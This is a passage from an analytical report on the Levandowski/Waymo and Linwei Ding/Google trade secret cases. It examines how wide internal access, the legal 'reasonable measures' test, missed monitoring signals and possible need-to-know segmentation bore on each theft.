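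A label does not control who can open a document, so Google could have restricted an unlabelled specification to ten people or opened one marked "Confidential" to everyone. But bad labelling can affect access indirectly. An author who doesn't understand the company's confidentiality levels may leave a sensitive document on the widest setting, and readers who keep seeing "Confidential" on trivial things will probably start to ignore it. It is unclear whether either happened with the charged documents. The cartoon is the only specific example in the reports, which do not give the number of the 105 that lacked a notice.

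Ding seems to have understood that the documents were confidential. In August 2022 Yuan Ye, the chairman of Rongshu, asked him on WeChat about a library at Google and whether confidentiality rules applied to it. Ding replied that the rules applied to the documents, but not to a person's knowledge once they have left the job. In an FBI interview that a judge later ruled inadmissible at trial, he also said he took "confidential" to mean confidential from competitors.

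Ding had an obvious interest in telling the FBI that, but it is a plausible description of how the label worked inside Google. In their employment agreements, Google's employees promised to hold all of the company's confidential information in strict confidence and to keep no copies after they left. Those promises protect the information from outsiders, but they do not bar an engineer in one department from opening another department's documents. If most people at Google read the label as Ding did, it would have done little to limit what they opened.

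### The documents Ding could not open

Ding could not open some documents on Moma. He resigned by email on 26 December 2023, giving 5 January as his last day. On 28 December, according to The Wire China, Google's logs recorded him trying to open a large number of internal documents, and Google's system denied him permission to view some of them. His account was still active at that point. Google suspended it later that night, after someone outside the company told it about his presentation to investors in Beijing. The next morning he went to the office and tried repeatedly to log in, but he no longer had any access.

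The refusals on 28 December are the only reported occasion on which Google's permissions stopped Ding from reading a document. They are good evidence that he could not read everything on Moma, and so that Google did not open all of it to everyone. Google may instead have reduced his permissions when he resigned, but no report mentions this, and it would have been odd to remove only some of his access when he had more than a week left in his job.

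The reports do not say what the closed documents were, how many there were, or why Ding wanted them. If they were about TPUs or data centre networks, Google was restricting some documents even within Ding's own field, which makes the prosecutors' description of its permissions more believable. If they were personnel files or plans for an unrelated product, the refusals are very weak evidence of how Google protected its AI hardware. In either case, the refusals came too late to affect the main theft, because Ding had finished uploading the 1,255 documents almost eight months earlier.

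## Did wide internal access weaken the claim that the files were secret?

Defence lawyers in both cases argued that it did. Information is a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable measures to protect it. In 2018 Uber's lawyers tried to show that Waymo had left its design server poorly protected, and in 2026 Ding's lawyers made much the same argument about Google's documents. The defence has not yet won either case with this argument. Uber settled before the jury could decide, Levandowski pleaded guilty, and Ding's jury convicted him on every count. But according to Ding's lawyers, that jury found only a small share of the alleged secrets proved. It is unclear whether wide access was the reason.

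### What the law requires

Section 1839(3) of title 18 of the U.S. Code (2021) defines a trade secret, both for prosecutors and for companies that sue under federal law. The definition covers almost any business, scientific or technical information, in any form, on two conditions. The owner must have taken "reasonable measures to keep such information secret", and the information must have economic value because other people don't know it. The second condition contains two ideas, so the Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in California and other western states, turns the definition into a three-part test:

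1. The information is actually secret. Other people who could profit from it do not generally know it and could not readily find it out by proper means.
2. The owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret.
3. The information has economic value, actual or potential, because it is secret.

Information that fails any part is not a trade secret, however badly the person who took it behaved.

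Wide internal access has little effect on the first part. A company has to share information with its engineers so that they can work, and if they keep their promises of confidentiality, its competitors still don't know it. Access matters mainly to the second part.

The measures have to be reasonable, which is a much lower standard than the best available. California's trade secret law, which Waymo also sued under, requires efforts that are "reasonable under the circumstances". Fisher Phillips' *Google Engineer Who Stole AI Trade Secrets Gets Guilty Verdict*, a law firm's note on the Ding case, describes the requirement as "basic, good-faith measures". If the law required the best available measures, a thief could use his own success as proof that there had been no trade secret to steal, because after almost any theft an expert can name a control that would have stopped it. Engineers who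 must ask for every file also work more slowly, and a sensible owner might decide that the extra safety isn't worth the delay.

So a company can give employees enough access to make theft easy and still keep legal protection for the material. Suppose the battery company opens its electrolyte recipe to all 1,000 engineers, who have signed confidentiality agreements and work behind locked doors. Any of them could photograph the recipe and sell it. But the recipe is probably still a trade secret, because no competitor knows it and the company has clearly tried to keep it secret. If the company instead emails the recipe to just one supplier who hasn't agreed to keep it confidential, it may lose that protection.

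The number of people who can open a file still counts as evidence. If even the company's caterers can open it, a jury may well doubt that the company cared about keeping it secret. But the statute doesn't limit how many people may have access, and jurors have to judge all of a company's measures together.

### Alsup's order of May 2017

A court first considered Waymo's protections in the spring of 2017, when the company asked for a preliminary injunction, an order restricting what Uber could do until the trial. Alsup ruled on 11 May, and the court unsealed the ruling four days later, according to Fortune's *Alphabet's Waymo Takes the Lead Against Uber in Federal Court* (2017). He found in *Waymo LLC v. Uber Technologies, Inc* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2017) that Waymo had made "a strong showing" that it used reasonable efforts to keep the files secret.

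That finding is weaker than it seems, because Uber had not disputed the point and Alsup had no need to ask how many people were on the server's list of authorised users, or how much each of them could copy. At that stage, Uber mainly argued that searches had found none of the files on its own servers and that it had developed its lidar independently. Alsup also applied a lenient standard. Waymo did not yet have to prove its case, and on the merits it only had to raise "serious questions". He told both sides not to let their experts rely on the order later in the lawsuit.

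Alsup looked much harder at whether the information was secret from the rest of the industry. Waymo had listed 121 trade secrets, and he thought many described general engineering ideas rather than Waymo's own designs. One concerned how laser diodes sit at the edge of a circuit board. Alsup wrote that a diode can only overhang the edge, sit back from it or line up with it exactly. Engineers already knew the advantages of each position, so Waymo could not claim the general approach.

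Waymo then narrowed this claim to one specific design choice, apparently a measurement, which is blacked out in the public version of the order. Alsup thought this choice would probably qualify as a trade secret. Uber's lidar used it too. An Uber engineer said Waymo had picked it because it "was easy to type", but Alsup was not persuaded.

The first secret on Waymo's list covered any lidar circuit board whose light sources were spaced in a certain way. Alsup dismissed it as "Optics 101" because the spacing followed from how a lens works.

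He concluded that the 14,000 files probably contained at least some trade secrets, but that not all 121 claims were valid. The claims he criticised failed because people outside Waymo already knew the ideas. His reasoning about those claims did not depend on how many people inside Waymo could read the files.

The order that followed required Uber to return the files by the end of May, keep Levandowski away from lidar work and account for everyone at the company who had seen any part of them. But Alsup refused to ban Uber from using all 121 claimed secrets before the trial. Courthouse News quotes him as writing that Waymo had "overreached in defining its trade secrets".

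### Uber's argument at trial

By February 2018 Uber was directly challenging Waymo's protections. Its lawyer Arturo Gonzalez focused on the full checkouts and the apparent lack of monitoring that Zbrozek had described. He asked Zbrozek whether anyone at Google had ever warned him that it was a bad idea to let people download everything from a server that held trade secrets. Gonzalez was implying that a company that really regarded the designs as secret would have warned him.

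Pierre-Yves Droz, the lidar engineer, testified the same day that Waymo put black domes over the sensors on its cars and made its vendors sign nondisclosure agreements. But he gave Uber another example when he admitted on cross-examination that he had once taken an old lidar device home and used it in an art installation at Burning Man, a festival in the Nevada desert. In its report on the day, Courthouse News wrote that Waymo had "struggled" to prove the files contained trade secrets.

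Gonzalez's questioning of Zbrozek produced good evidence that an insider could easily take the designs, but weaker evidence on the legal test, because colleagues who make full checkouts don't reveal anything to a competitor. The vendor agreements, the domes, the server's encryption and its user list were meant to keep information from people outside the project, which is what the test mostly concerns. Droz's art installation is closer to the kind of lapse that can make a company lose its protection, because the device left Waymo's control. But festival visitors could not have learned much about circuit board designs by looking at an old sensor, and a jury might have forgiven one careless act.

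Uber and Waymo settled the next day, so the jury never decided. The question came up again in Levandowski's prosecution, where the government faced the stricter standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt. The U.S. Department of Justice had charged him over 33 files, 26 from the design server and seven from the shared drive, and would have had to prove that each one passed all three parts of the test. Prosecutors later wrote that this was clearly going to be the main dispute in the case. In late 2019 the two sides disagreed over how precisely the government had to identify the secrets. The government argued that each document, taken as a whole, was a trade secret, so it did not need to identify particular ideas as Waymo had tried to do.

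Levandowski's guilty plea in March 2020 ended that dispute before it reached a jury. His admission that the weekly tracking document was a trade secret implied that Google had taken reasonable measures to protect it. The plea did not settle whether Google had adequately protected the design server, or whether any of the 26 files from it were trade secrets. Even for the tracking document, an admission made in exchange for a deal is weaker evidence than a finding after a contested trial.

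### The defence argument in Ding's case

Ding's case went to a verdict. His lawyer Lora Krsulich told the jury in her opening statement that the 105 charged documents failed every part of the test. She said that much of the technology was not secret because Google had already published it in patents. She also denied that the documents had value on their own, comparing each to one piece of a complex puzzle, and said that the value came from the billions of dollars Google had put into its AI infrastructure. Bloomberg Government reports that she accused prosecutors and Google of turning the company's rules for employees into criminal laws, and told jurors that being a bad employee is not a crime.

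The defence relied heavily on the remaining part, reasonable measures, and this was where Grant Fondo used the 160,000 figure and the labelling mistakes.

Fondo's argument was better than Uber's because it concerned how many people could open each file. If almost everyone at Google could open a chip specification, jurors could fairly ask what Google had done to keep it secret. For Uber, Gonzalez had complained mainly that each user of the design server could copy everything on it. But the legal test applies to each piece of information separately, and a file does not become less secret because its readers can also open thousands of others.

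Google's best answer was probably its confidentiality agreements, which gave it some control over what those readers did with the documents. Jurors might also have accepted that a company with tens of thousands of engineers can't always predict who will need a document. But if a confidentiality promise were enough by itself, the "reasonable measures" requirement would mean very little, because a company could meet it while opening every file to its whole staff.

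Judge Chhabria limited testimony from the defence's expert, James Pooley, to best practices and tradeoffs. According to MLex, the same order barred him from discussing what Google did after it learned of the copying. If Google tightened permissions after the theft, Pooley could not cite that as an example of what it could have done earlier.

Even the testimony that Chhabria allowed could have helped either side. Best practices give jurors a standard for judging Google, but by definition they exceed what the law requires. Hearing an expert explain the tradeoffs also makes it easier to believe that a reasonable company would choose wide access.

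### The verdict and the 97 unproved secrets

The jury took three hours to convict Ding on all 14 counts. On the verdict form, jurors also had to mark which documents they believed were trade secrets that Ding had stolen, Bloomberg Government reports.

Ding's lawyers say that 97 of the 112 alleged secrets failed, which would mean the jury accepted 15. Their count is probably accurate, because Chhabria had the verdict form and would have noticed an error.

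The 112 items on the form were probably the 105 documents plus each of the seven categories as a whole. The statute allows this because it includes "compilations" among the things that can be trade secrets. This explanation seems simpler than supposing that seven documents were listed twice, though no published account confirms it. If it is right, and the jury marked all seven categories as proved, then the jury accepted only eight individual documents. Under either explanation, it accepted at most 15 of the 105 documents, or one in seven.

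It is less clear that the jury rejected the other 97. MLex reports that in February the defence wrote that the jury "found that the government had failed to prove" them. A month later, in MLex's summary, the defence said more cautiously that the jury "did not find" them proven. Jurors might have left an item unmarked because they thought it was not a trade secret, could not agree, or never got to it. They needed only one stolen trade secret in a category to convict on that count of theft, and three hours of deliberation comes to less than two minutes per document, so they can hardly have discussed each one with care.

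Nothing made public shows that wide access was the reason the 97 documents were not proven to be trade secrets. The jury may have decided that Google had disclosed some of the information in its patents, that some documents were worth little on their own, or that some lacked confidentiality labels. Comparing the verdict form with Google's permission settings would show whether fewer people could open the proven documents than the rest.

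The convictions show that the defence's broadest claim failed. Fondo had argued that none of the documents qualified as trade secrets because Google had not taken reasonable measures to keep them secret, and the jury must have disagreed about at least one item in each category. The convictions do not establish that a document open to 160,000 people can be a trade secret, because Fondo had used that figure only for "many" of the documents, and the few that the jury accepted may all have had much smaller audiences.

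### Chhabria's rulings after the trial

Ding's lawyers used the 97 in their attempt to overturn the convictions. They argued that the government had charged so much that it left gaps in the evidence for essential parts of the crimes. Chhabria was not persuaded. He wrote in his order of 29 June, quoted by MLex, that Ding "surreptitiously uploaded Google's trade secrets", so he evidently accepted that at least some of the material qualified as trade secrets. He had also told the lawyers at a hearing in May that by December 2023 Ding "had already stolen the trade secrets", according to Courthouse News.

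Published accounts of Chhabria's rulings and hearings do not quote him on whether Google's measures were reasonable. They deal almost entirely with whom Ding meant to benefit. Chhabria may have discussed the measures in the June order, since Ding's motion contested the theft counts as well as the espionage counts. When he threw out the espionage convictions in August, he said the evidence supported the guilty verdict on theft, according to The Standard's *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*.

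Fisher Phillips writes that the court considered Google's practices reasonable measures, which probably overstates the judge's role. A judge ruling on a request for acquittal asks only whether a reasonable jury could have convicted on the evidence. By upholding the theft counts, Chhabria accepted that a jury could find Google's measures reasonable for at least some of the material. A judge has more freedom to weigh the evidence himself when a defendant asks for a new trial, so Chhabria's refusal of that request supports Google slightly more strongly.

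If Ding challenges the evidence that Google took reasonable measures to keep the files secret, the appeal court will probably also ask only whether a reasonable jury could have found that it did. Even if he lost on that point, other companies might still not know how many employees can access a document before it stops being a trade secret.

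## Why did monitoring not stop either theft?

Google's logs recorded both thefts as they happened, but nobody at Google looked at the relevant entries until much later. Google found Levandowski's download about ten months after he made it, and Ding's main uploads about 19 months after they began. Google checked Levandowski's activity because of a run of resignations, and Ding's because of a tip from outside the company, rather than because it had noticed the copying.

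### How Google found Levandowski's download

Gary Brown, the Google engineer who traced the download, reconstructed most of what Levandowski did on his work laptop in December 2015. Alsup relied on Brown's account in his ruling, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Plaintiff's Motion* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, May 2017). Wiping the laptop did not hide Levandowski's steps, so Google must have kept the important records elsewhere.

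Each of Levandowski's steps looks ordinary by itself. New users search for instructions, the project's engineers made full checkouts, and people sometimes reinstall an operating system. The sequence looks much more suspicious, because in 15 days a senior manager learned how to log in to a server, copied everything on it, attached a memory card to his laptop for eight hours and wiped the laptop. An analyst who saw all of this would probably have called him, but as far as the public record shows, nobody at Google connected these steps until 2016.

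Google already had some reason to watch Levandowski. In April 2017 Waymo's lawyers questioned him for six hours, and he refused to answer more than 400 times. In *Waymo vs. Uber*, Harris learned a good deal from the questions alone. One of the lawyers said that Google had worried about conflicts of interest when it discovered that Levandowski was involved in two start-ups, 510 Systems and Anthony's Robots. In 2013 a supplier called Google because a company named Odin Wave had ordered a part similar to Google's own, and Waymo accused Levandowski of founding Odin Wave. A lawyer's questions aren't evidence, and Waymo wanted to make Levandowski look dishonest. But the story also makes Google look careless, which is some reason to believe it.

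Levandowski resigned on 27 January 2016. If Google had checked his recent activity that week, it would have found the download about seven months before Uber bought Otto. It began to investigate only that summer, after more engineers had left to join him. Courthouse News quotes an email from July 2016 in which John Krafcik, the head of the self-driving project, told the head of human resources, "FYI – two people to Otto...need a plan..." He probably meant Sameer Kshirsagar and the manufacturing engineer Radu Raduta, who both left for Otto late that month. Uber argued that Waymo was looking for a way to hurt a competitor, and Waymo said the sudden departures had made it suspicious, but on either account Google checked the logs because of the resignations.

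Brown found the download around October. In *Order re*, a ruling on an evidence dispute, Magistrate Judge Jacqueline Corley (2017) wrote that Waymo's lawyers had initiated his investigation. Brown had testified that he keeps nothing that "was not deemed explicitly relevant for what we are trying to prove", and Corley ordered Waymo to disclose what its lawyers had told him. His answer raises a fair question about what he left out, but it casts little doubt on the download itself, which Uber did not deny. It also suggests that Google was by then building a case rather than responding to an alarm.

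Google's security team also ran its own investigation. In another *Order re*, Corley (2017) let Waymo keep that investigation confidential, so someone may have noticed the download earlier. This seems unlikely, because Waymo had to prove that it protected its secrets, and an alarm from December 2015 would have been useful evidence unless Google had ignored it.

The most famous clue came roughly two months after Brown learned of the download. On 13 December 2016, an employee of Gorilla Circuits, which made parts for Waymo's lidar, accidentally emailed a Waymo employee drawings of an Uber circuit board. The board resembled Waymo's own, which gave Waymo a reason to think that Uber was using its designs. Waymo sued in February 2017 and put the email near the start of its complaint.

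### What Uber's investigators had already found

Lawyers for Uber and Otto had evidence of the copying before Google did. In March 2016, while Uber was preparing to buy Otto, they hired Stroz Friedberg, a digital forensics firm, to find out whether Levandowski and four colleagues had kept confidential Google material. The firm interviewed all five and collected their computers, phones and online accounts. It delivered its *Summary Report Project Unicorn Investigation* (2016) on 5 August.

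Levandowski told the investigators that he had recently found Google source code, design files and laser files on five disks in a closet at home. He said he told Uber about them on 11 March. By his account, one executive told him to preserve the disks, Travis Kalanick told him to "do what he needed to do", and he took them to a shredding company. The investigators found that company's receipt for five disks, dated three days later, but could not connect it to him.

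He also said that he had last opened the material on those disks by January 2015, almost a year before the theft. That is hard to reconcile with later testimony. The disks came from a Drobo storage device, and Andy Crain, Waymo's forensic expert, told the jury that Levandowski had copied the bundle of stolen files to a Drobo device. The shredded disks may therefore have held one of the copies.

The investigators made their most important find on Levandowski's personal laptop, where system logs showed that he had moved a folder called "chauffeur-svn", containing about 24,000 files, to the trash on 14 December 2015. The number is higher than 14,107 probably because it includes folders and the spare copies that Subversion keeps of the files it downloads. Stroz Friedberg wrote that the deletion "could be a good-faith effort" to get rid of Google's material before he left. Waymo's lawyers obtained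 the report in September 2017, after an appeal court ordered Uber to hand it over, and one of them told Alsup that the deletion instead showed "guilty knowledge", Kendall reports.

Waymo's reading is much more convincing, but only to someone who has seen Google's logs. They showed that Levandowski had downloaded the files three days before he deleted them, from a server he had apparently never used before. An employee clearing old work off his laptop would not have put 14,000 new files on it first. Neither Stroz Friedberg, which had the laptop, nor Google, which had the logs, had both.

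The firm also missed the other copies. Melanie Maugeri, who managed its digital forensics, testified that she examined only the equipment Levandowski handed over. According to the Los Angeles Times, she said nobody had told her to check for transfers to external drives, and she had no time to do so in the schedule.

Several of Uber's in-house and outside lawyers received the report in August 2016, before Uber announced the purchase, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Engineer Left Trail of Deleted Files En Route to Uber*. Bill Gurley, an Uber board member, testified that he voted for the deal without reading the report because he had heard it had "come back clean". Uber's lawyers later acknowledged in court that people at the company had seen the report and knew Levandowski had taken files, according to Courthouse News' *Uber Says It Knew About Theft of Waymo Secrets*.

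Levandowski said in his interview that he routinely kept Google files on his own devices, that colleagues commonly shared work through Dropbox, and that he used USB drives to carry data to the test cars. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but Stroz Friedberg also found about 50,000 of his Google emails on the personal laptop, which he had downloaded in September 2014, well over a year before the theft. If other people on the project worked the same way, a memory card in a work laptop would not have looked strange either.

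### The uploads that Google missed in 2022 and 2023

By the time of Ding's theft, Google monitored its employees' computers quite closely. According to the US Department of Justice, it logged file transfers to services such as Google Drive and Dropbox. It also collected badge records, login locations and other signals in one database, which automated tools and human analysts regularly checked for malicious activity. Yet Ding uploaded 1,255 documents to a private account over almost a year without anyone questioning him.

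Google's witnesses gave two explanations at Ding's trial, one of which was the volume of monitoring data. The Wire China reports that a system called Santa, which monitors activity on Google's computers, records about 3 trillion data points a day. Separate software that tracks uploads and downloads records 6 million events a day.

Alphabet had about 190,000 employees at the time, so 3 trillion data points a day is about 16 million per person, and nearly all of them must come from programs running in the background. The 6 million transfers a day are a more useful figure, equal to about 32 per employee per day and roughly two billion over the period of Ding's main uploads. His 1,255 documents were less than one in a million of those. Even on his first day, when he uploaded 129 files, he made only about four times as many transfers as the average employee, if the software counted each file once.

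The other explanation was that Ding's copies lacked the identifying context Google's software relied on, as Eslinger (2026) reported in *Google Engineer Cut-And-Pasted To Evade Security, Jury Told*. Without it, the software may have had trouble distinguishing a copied chip specification from a personal document.

Both explanations are reasonable but incomplete. Google could see who was uploading files and where they went, even though nobody can read six million entries a day and software can't flag what it fails to recognise. One engineer sending nearly 600 documents to a private account in three months is unusual whatever the documents contain. Investigators later found that many of the file names matched Google's internal codenames for its most advanced AI chips. Searching the upload records for those codenames might have identified Ding in 2022.

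If an early alarm had led someone to call Ding about his first 129 files within a week of their upload, he might not have taken any of the documents covered by the later theft charges. The theft counts start about ten days after that upload.

### The alert over 66 files

Google did catch Ding once, after he uploaded 66 files from China to his second private account on 2 December 2023. Some contained information about Google employees, and the security team worried that he might be planning to change jobs and take colleagues with him. Google's witnesses apparently did not explain why its systems caught these 66 files and missed the earlier 1,255. Perhaps the 66 still had the identifying information that the others lacked.

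Bradley Fuller, a senior investigator, interviewed Ding by video on 8 December. It was 9am in California and 1am in China. Fuller testified that the room was very dark and that Ding looked "slightly disheveled" and did not seem to be in the office. Ding said he had uploaded the files as evidence of his work at Google. He denied looking for another job or already having one, although he had been running Zhisuan for at least six months.

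Fuller then had Ding sign a "self-deletion affidavit" declaring that he had searched all his devices and accounts for non-public information from his job, and had "permanently deleted and/or destroyed all copies". Fuller closed the case. The earlier documents were still in Ding's other private account, where the FBI found them in January.

This was Google's best chance to discover the theft by itself, and Fuller could have done so with existing technology. Three weeks later, Google searched the history of Ding's network activity and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. The same search on 8 December would have found them. Accepting a signed promise may be sensible when an honest employee has copied a few files by mistake, but it relies on the suspect to report how much he took.

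The badge records should also have made Fuller doubt him. Ding had left his badge with an intern and asked her to scan it so that he would seem to be at work. She did so on 4 and 6 December, and again on 8 December, the day of the interview. According to the indictment, Google had an "Impossible Location Signal" that alerted the security team when an employee's badge and network connection were in different places. The Wire China reports that Google did not flag the mismatch. If Google had automatically limited Ding's network access because he was in China, as its policy required, then one of its systems had correctly located him there while its badge records placed him in California.

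The intern's testimony suggests one reason for the failure. She said that after Google required people to return to the office in 2023, it was not unusual for employees to scan badges for each other. If many employees worked from home while colleagues scanned their badges, the alert would often have gone off for people who were only avoiding the commute, and analysts would have had good reason to take it less seriously. Google has not said whether that happened.

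### The tip and the search of the logs

On 14 December, six days after Fuller's interview, Ding booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January. He resigned on 26 December. Late on 28 December, someone outside Google told the company that Ding had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of Zhisuan. Nobody has publicly identified that person.

Google then suspended Ding's account within about an hour. The next morning it remotely locked his laptop, half an hour after he began deleting files from it. Its investigators searched the logs, found the old uploads and referred the case to the FBI on 5 January. Agents searched his house on 6 January, the day before his flight.

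The speed of this response makes the previous 19 months harder to excuse. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former Defense Intelligence Agency official who tracks Chinese economic espionage cases, told The Wire China that Google's work on insider threats was "horrific" and described "a lot of failures all the way around". He was judging from outside the company and with hindsight. His criticism seems fair for December 2023, when Google had a suspect, a false badge record and logs that it did not search. But the evidence does not support such harsh criticism for 2022, when Google had to find one engineer's uploads among about two billion transfers, using software that could not recognise what he was taking.

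### How wide access makes theft harder to notice

A monitoring alarm is useful only if thieves do something that honest employees rarely do, and what honest employees do depends partly on their permissions.

Suppose the battery company opens all 10,000 of its files to its 1,000 engineers, and each engineer copies the whole set when she gets a new laptop, once every two years. That makes 500 full copies a year, or about two every working day. If one engineer makes an extra copy in order to sell it, an alarm for large downloads would go off for her and for 500 innocent people, and whoever answers it would soon stop checking with the engineers who set it off.

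Now suppose that each engineer can open only her own team's 50 files. To take more, she has to try other teams' folders or ask for permission, and the company can review the resulting refusals and requests. Forty refusals in an afternoon would stand out if honest engineers rarely got any. But if managers keep the access lists badly and everyone runs into closed folders every day, refusals become as uninformative as the large downloads were. These limits also would not expose someone like Maria, whose job requires her to open everything.

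Levandowski's checkout fits the first half of this argument very well. All the hardware engineers made full checkouts, so Zbrozek, who ran the server, saw nothing alarming in one, and it would have been hard for even the best download alarm to distinguish Levandowski from his colleagues. The case fits the second half less well. Narrower permissions are supposed to make people request access, and Levandowski did have to request an account, but he got one within about a week. Prosecutors later cited the request to show that he was not a regular user. It could have helped in 2015 only if the person handling it had asked why the head of lidar suddenly needed the server, and had not simply accepted a plausible answer.

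Wide access explains less in Ding's case. It probably made his reading unremarkable, since an engineer with permission to read about the whole data centre can open hundreds of documents without attracting attention. But Google also monitored its network for files being sent out, and no employee was allowed to keep its secrets in a private account. That monitoring could have caught him regardless of how many documents he was allowed to read, and it failed for other reasons.

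Google's permissions blocked Ding from opening some documents on 28 December, two days after he resigned. When a departing engineer tries to open a large number of files and fails on some of them, that is about as clear a warning as refusals can give. But The Wire China reports that the outside tip, not an internal alarm, alerted the security team that night. The refusals were only hours old by then, so someone might have noticed them the next day without the tip.

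In these two cases, one request and one set of refusals came before Google knew of the theft, and neither led anyone to discover it. This is only weak evidence against narrower permissions. Ding had finished his main uploads almost eight months before the refusals. Levandowski's request came before his download, but nothing in the public record suggests that anyone asked him why he wanted the account. If a refused request has ever led Google to a would-be thief before he copied anything, the case probably never reached a court.

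## What would segmentation have changed in each theft?

Dividing Project Chauffeur's design server by subject would not have kept any of the charged files from Levandowski, because those on the server all concerned lidar and he ran the lidar team. A rule against giving accounts to managers who didn't use the server would have kept all 26 of those files from him, but only if someone had enforced it when he asked for an account. The effect on Ding is harder to determine, but a need-to-know rule would probably have denied him access to between two and five of the seven categories of trade secrets. The categories still open to him would have been the most useful to his start-up.

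### How much a need-to-know rule can prevent

Let T be the set of files a thief took, and J the set of files his job required him to read. A need-to-know rule leaves everything in J open to him, so it can withhold only the files in T that are outside J. The usual notation for those files is T \ J, and bars around a set mean the number of files in it. The share of the theft that the rule could have prevented is therefore at most

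|T \ J| / |T|

Suppose the battery company has opened all its files to everyone, and an engineer on the electrolyte team copies 200 of them, including her own team's 50, before she leaves for a competitor. If her job required only those 50, the rule would have withheld the other 150, or 75% of what she took. But her manager might say that she also needed 100 of the others, because an electrolyte has to suit the rest of the battery. The rule would then have withheld only 50 files, or 25%. The share withheld from the same theft therefore depends on the manager's view of what her job required.

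The answer depends heavily on what "required" means. On a strict reading, J contains only the files someone had to open for their current tasks, which makes J smaller and the preventable share larger. On a loose reading, it contains everything related to the person's duties, which is how prosecutors described Google's own rule in Ding's case. Neither reading is obviously correct, so it makes sense to work out the share under both.

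The formula also assumes that a thief who can't open a folder gives up, but he might ask for access or get a colleague to copy the files. And it counts every file equally. If the electrolyte recipe was among the engineer's own 50 files, withholding the other 150 may not have helped the company much.

### The charged lidar designs

Levandowski's federal indictment lists the location of every charged file. All 26 from the design server were in one folder, projects/Laser, which had a subfolder for each of several lidar designs. These 26 files came from seven of the subfolders.

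| Subfolder | Charged files | What they describe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GBr | 10 | Six laser boards, three receiver circuits and a motor |
| PBr | 7 | Five receiver circuits, a motor and a flexible circuit board |
| TBr | 3 | Receiver circuits |
| YBr | 2 | A laser driver and a receiver module |
| CBr | 2 | A laser test circuit and a simulation of it |
| KBr | 1 | A circuit that controls the laser pulse |
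| BBr | 1 | A laser driver |

GBr is short for Grizzly Bear. According to TechYes, the third version of this sensor cost about $4,000, compared with $75,000 for one from the lidar company Velodyne. The GBr designs were probably among the most valuable files on the server, and they were clearly part of Levandowski's area of work.

The obvious way to divide a car project's files is by subsystem, with lidar in one part and the rest of the car's electronics in others. The head of lidar would have had permission to read the lidar part. On the loose reading, J therefore includes all of projects/Laser, and the rule would have withheld none of the 26 charged files.

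Dividing access more finely, with a separate list of readers for each sensor, would have limited what some of Levandowski's staff could take. An engineer who worked only on Grizzly Bear could have taken 10 of the 26 files, and one who worked only on KBr could have taken one. But Levandowski was in charge of all the sensors, so he would have been on all seven lists.

The strict reading gives the opposite answer. Prosecutors wrote that Levandowski was not a regular user of the server, and he seems to have led the team without an account on it until December 2015. If his work required none of the server's files, J contains none of them, and the rule would have withheld all 26.

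The evidence for the strict reading is fairly good, though he may still have needed to see some of the designs. As a manager, he might have needed to look at a circuit on a colleague's screen or in a presentation without needing a copy of every board.

### The other 14,000 files

The charged files were a tiny part of what Levandowski took. Waymo's *A note on our lawsuit against Otto* (2017) describes the download as design files for its "various hardware systems", and Waymo's *First Amended Complaint* (2017) calls it "a wide range" of confidential files. Dividing access by subsystem would have made a large difference. Lidar folders made up 2 of the 9.7 gigabytes, according to the sworn declaration that CleanTechnica describes, so limiting him to those folders would have withheld up to 7.7 gigabytes, or 79% of the data.

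Nobody has published a count of files by folder. If the average file size were the same in every folder, 79% of the data would be about 11,200 of the 14,107 files. The true number could be much higher or lower, because a circuit board layout can be many times larger than a simple schematic.

The 79% is also a maximum, because the lidar team needed the shared component library to open and edit its designs and would have had to keep access to it. If the library took up 3 gigabytes, for example, the rule would have withheld 4.7 gigabytes, or 48%.

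This limit might not have protected Waymo much, because it would have left Levandowski with every lidar design on the server. The lawsuit and the prosecution were both about lidar, and prosecutors did not charge any of the server's other files. Those files could still have been useful, since a new self-driving truck company needs other electronics too. But according to the U.S. Department of Justice, Levandowski had promised Uber custom lidar on a very short timetable.

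### The seven files from the drive

No change to the design server would have protected the seven charged files Levandowski took from the shared drive. One of them was the weekly tracking document, the only file he was convicted of stealing. Even if Google had never given him an account on the design server, prosecutors could still have charged him with the same crime and obtained the same guilty plea.

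Six of the seven were about lidar. Two were presentations, one on the fibre laser and one on an engineering problem with a rotating part. He took the other four on 4 January 2016: two sets of calibration instructions, a guide to checking the laser's position, and a manual for testing and assembling the short-range sensor. On the loose reading, he was entitled to all of them. On the strict reading, the technicians who calibrated and tested the sensors needed those last four, but he, as their manager, perhaps did not. If so, a need-to-know rule would have withheld four of the seven.

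The tracking document is difficult to exclude on either reading, because its purpose was to tell the team leads what everyone was doing. Google could have split it so that each lead saw only their own team's goals and problems. Levandowski would then have taken less, but the document would have lost most of its usefulness to the honest leads.

Over all 33 charged files, need-to-know would therefore have withheld none on the loose reading and 30 on the strict one.

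### Ding's seven categories

For Ding, T is best measured in categories, because nobody has published a list of the 105 charged documents. The US Department of Justice described his job and the seven categories in its February 2025 indictment but did not match the categories to the job. The table matches them as far as the evidence allows.

| Category | Did his job require it? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
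| GPU software | Yes | He wrote software that made GPUs run efficiently |
| GPU machines and systems | Probably | His software ran on them |
| TPU software | Unclear | It depends on how much of his work concerned TPUs |
| TPU chips, machines and systems | Unclear | The same, and the category mixes chip details with descriptions of whole systems |
| SmartNIC software | Unclear | Google used the card to improve its GPU products, but nobody has said he worked on its software |
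| TPU chip components | Probably not | Managing groups of chips seldom requires this much detail about each one |
| SmartNIC chip | Probably not | The design of a network chip is a long way from GPU software |

On the strictest reading, Ding's job required only the GPU software, and a need-to-know rule would have closed the other six of the seven categories to him. On the loosest reading, the rule would have closed none, since prosecutors wrote that Google let him read about the data centres' hardware and software because of his responsibilities. Most likely, it would have closed between two and five, depending on how many of the three unclear categories his work required.

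The Wire China reports that Ding worked on both TPUs and GPUs, which favours the lower end. A 2023 investor pitch by Ding and Yuan Ye, Rongshu's chairman, points the same way but is not good evidence. In it they said that Ding had "led the system design and development of Google Accelerator", and if that were true, almost everything he took would have been part of his job. But he was a mid-level engineer trying to raise millions of dollars, which gave him a reason to exaggerate his seniority. He later gave an investor the name of a Google vice president he had never met as a referee, with an email address that prosecutors said Ding had set up himself.

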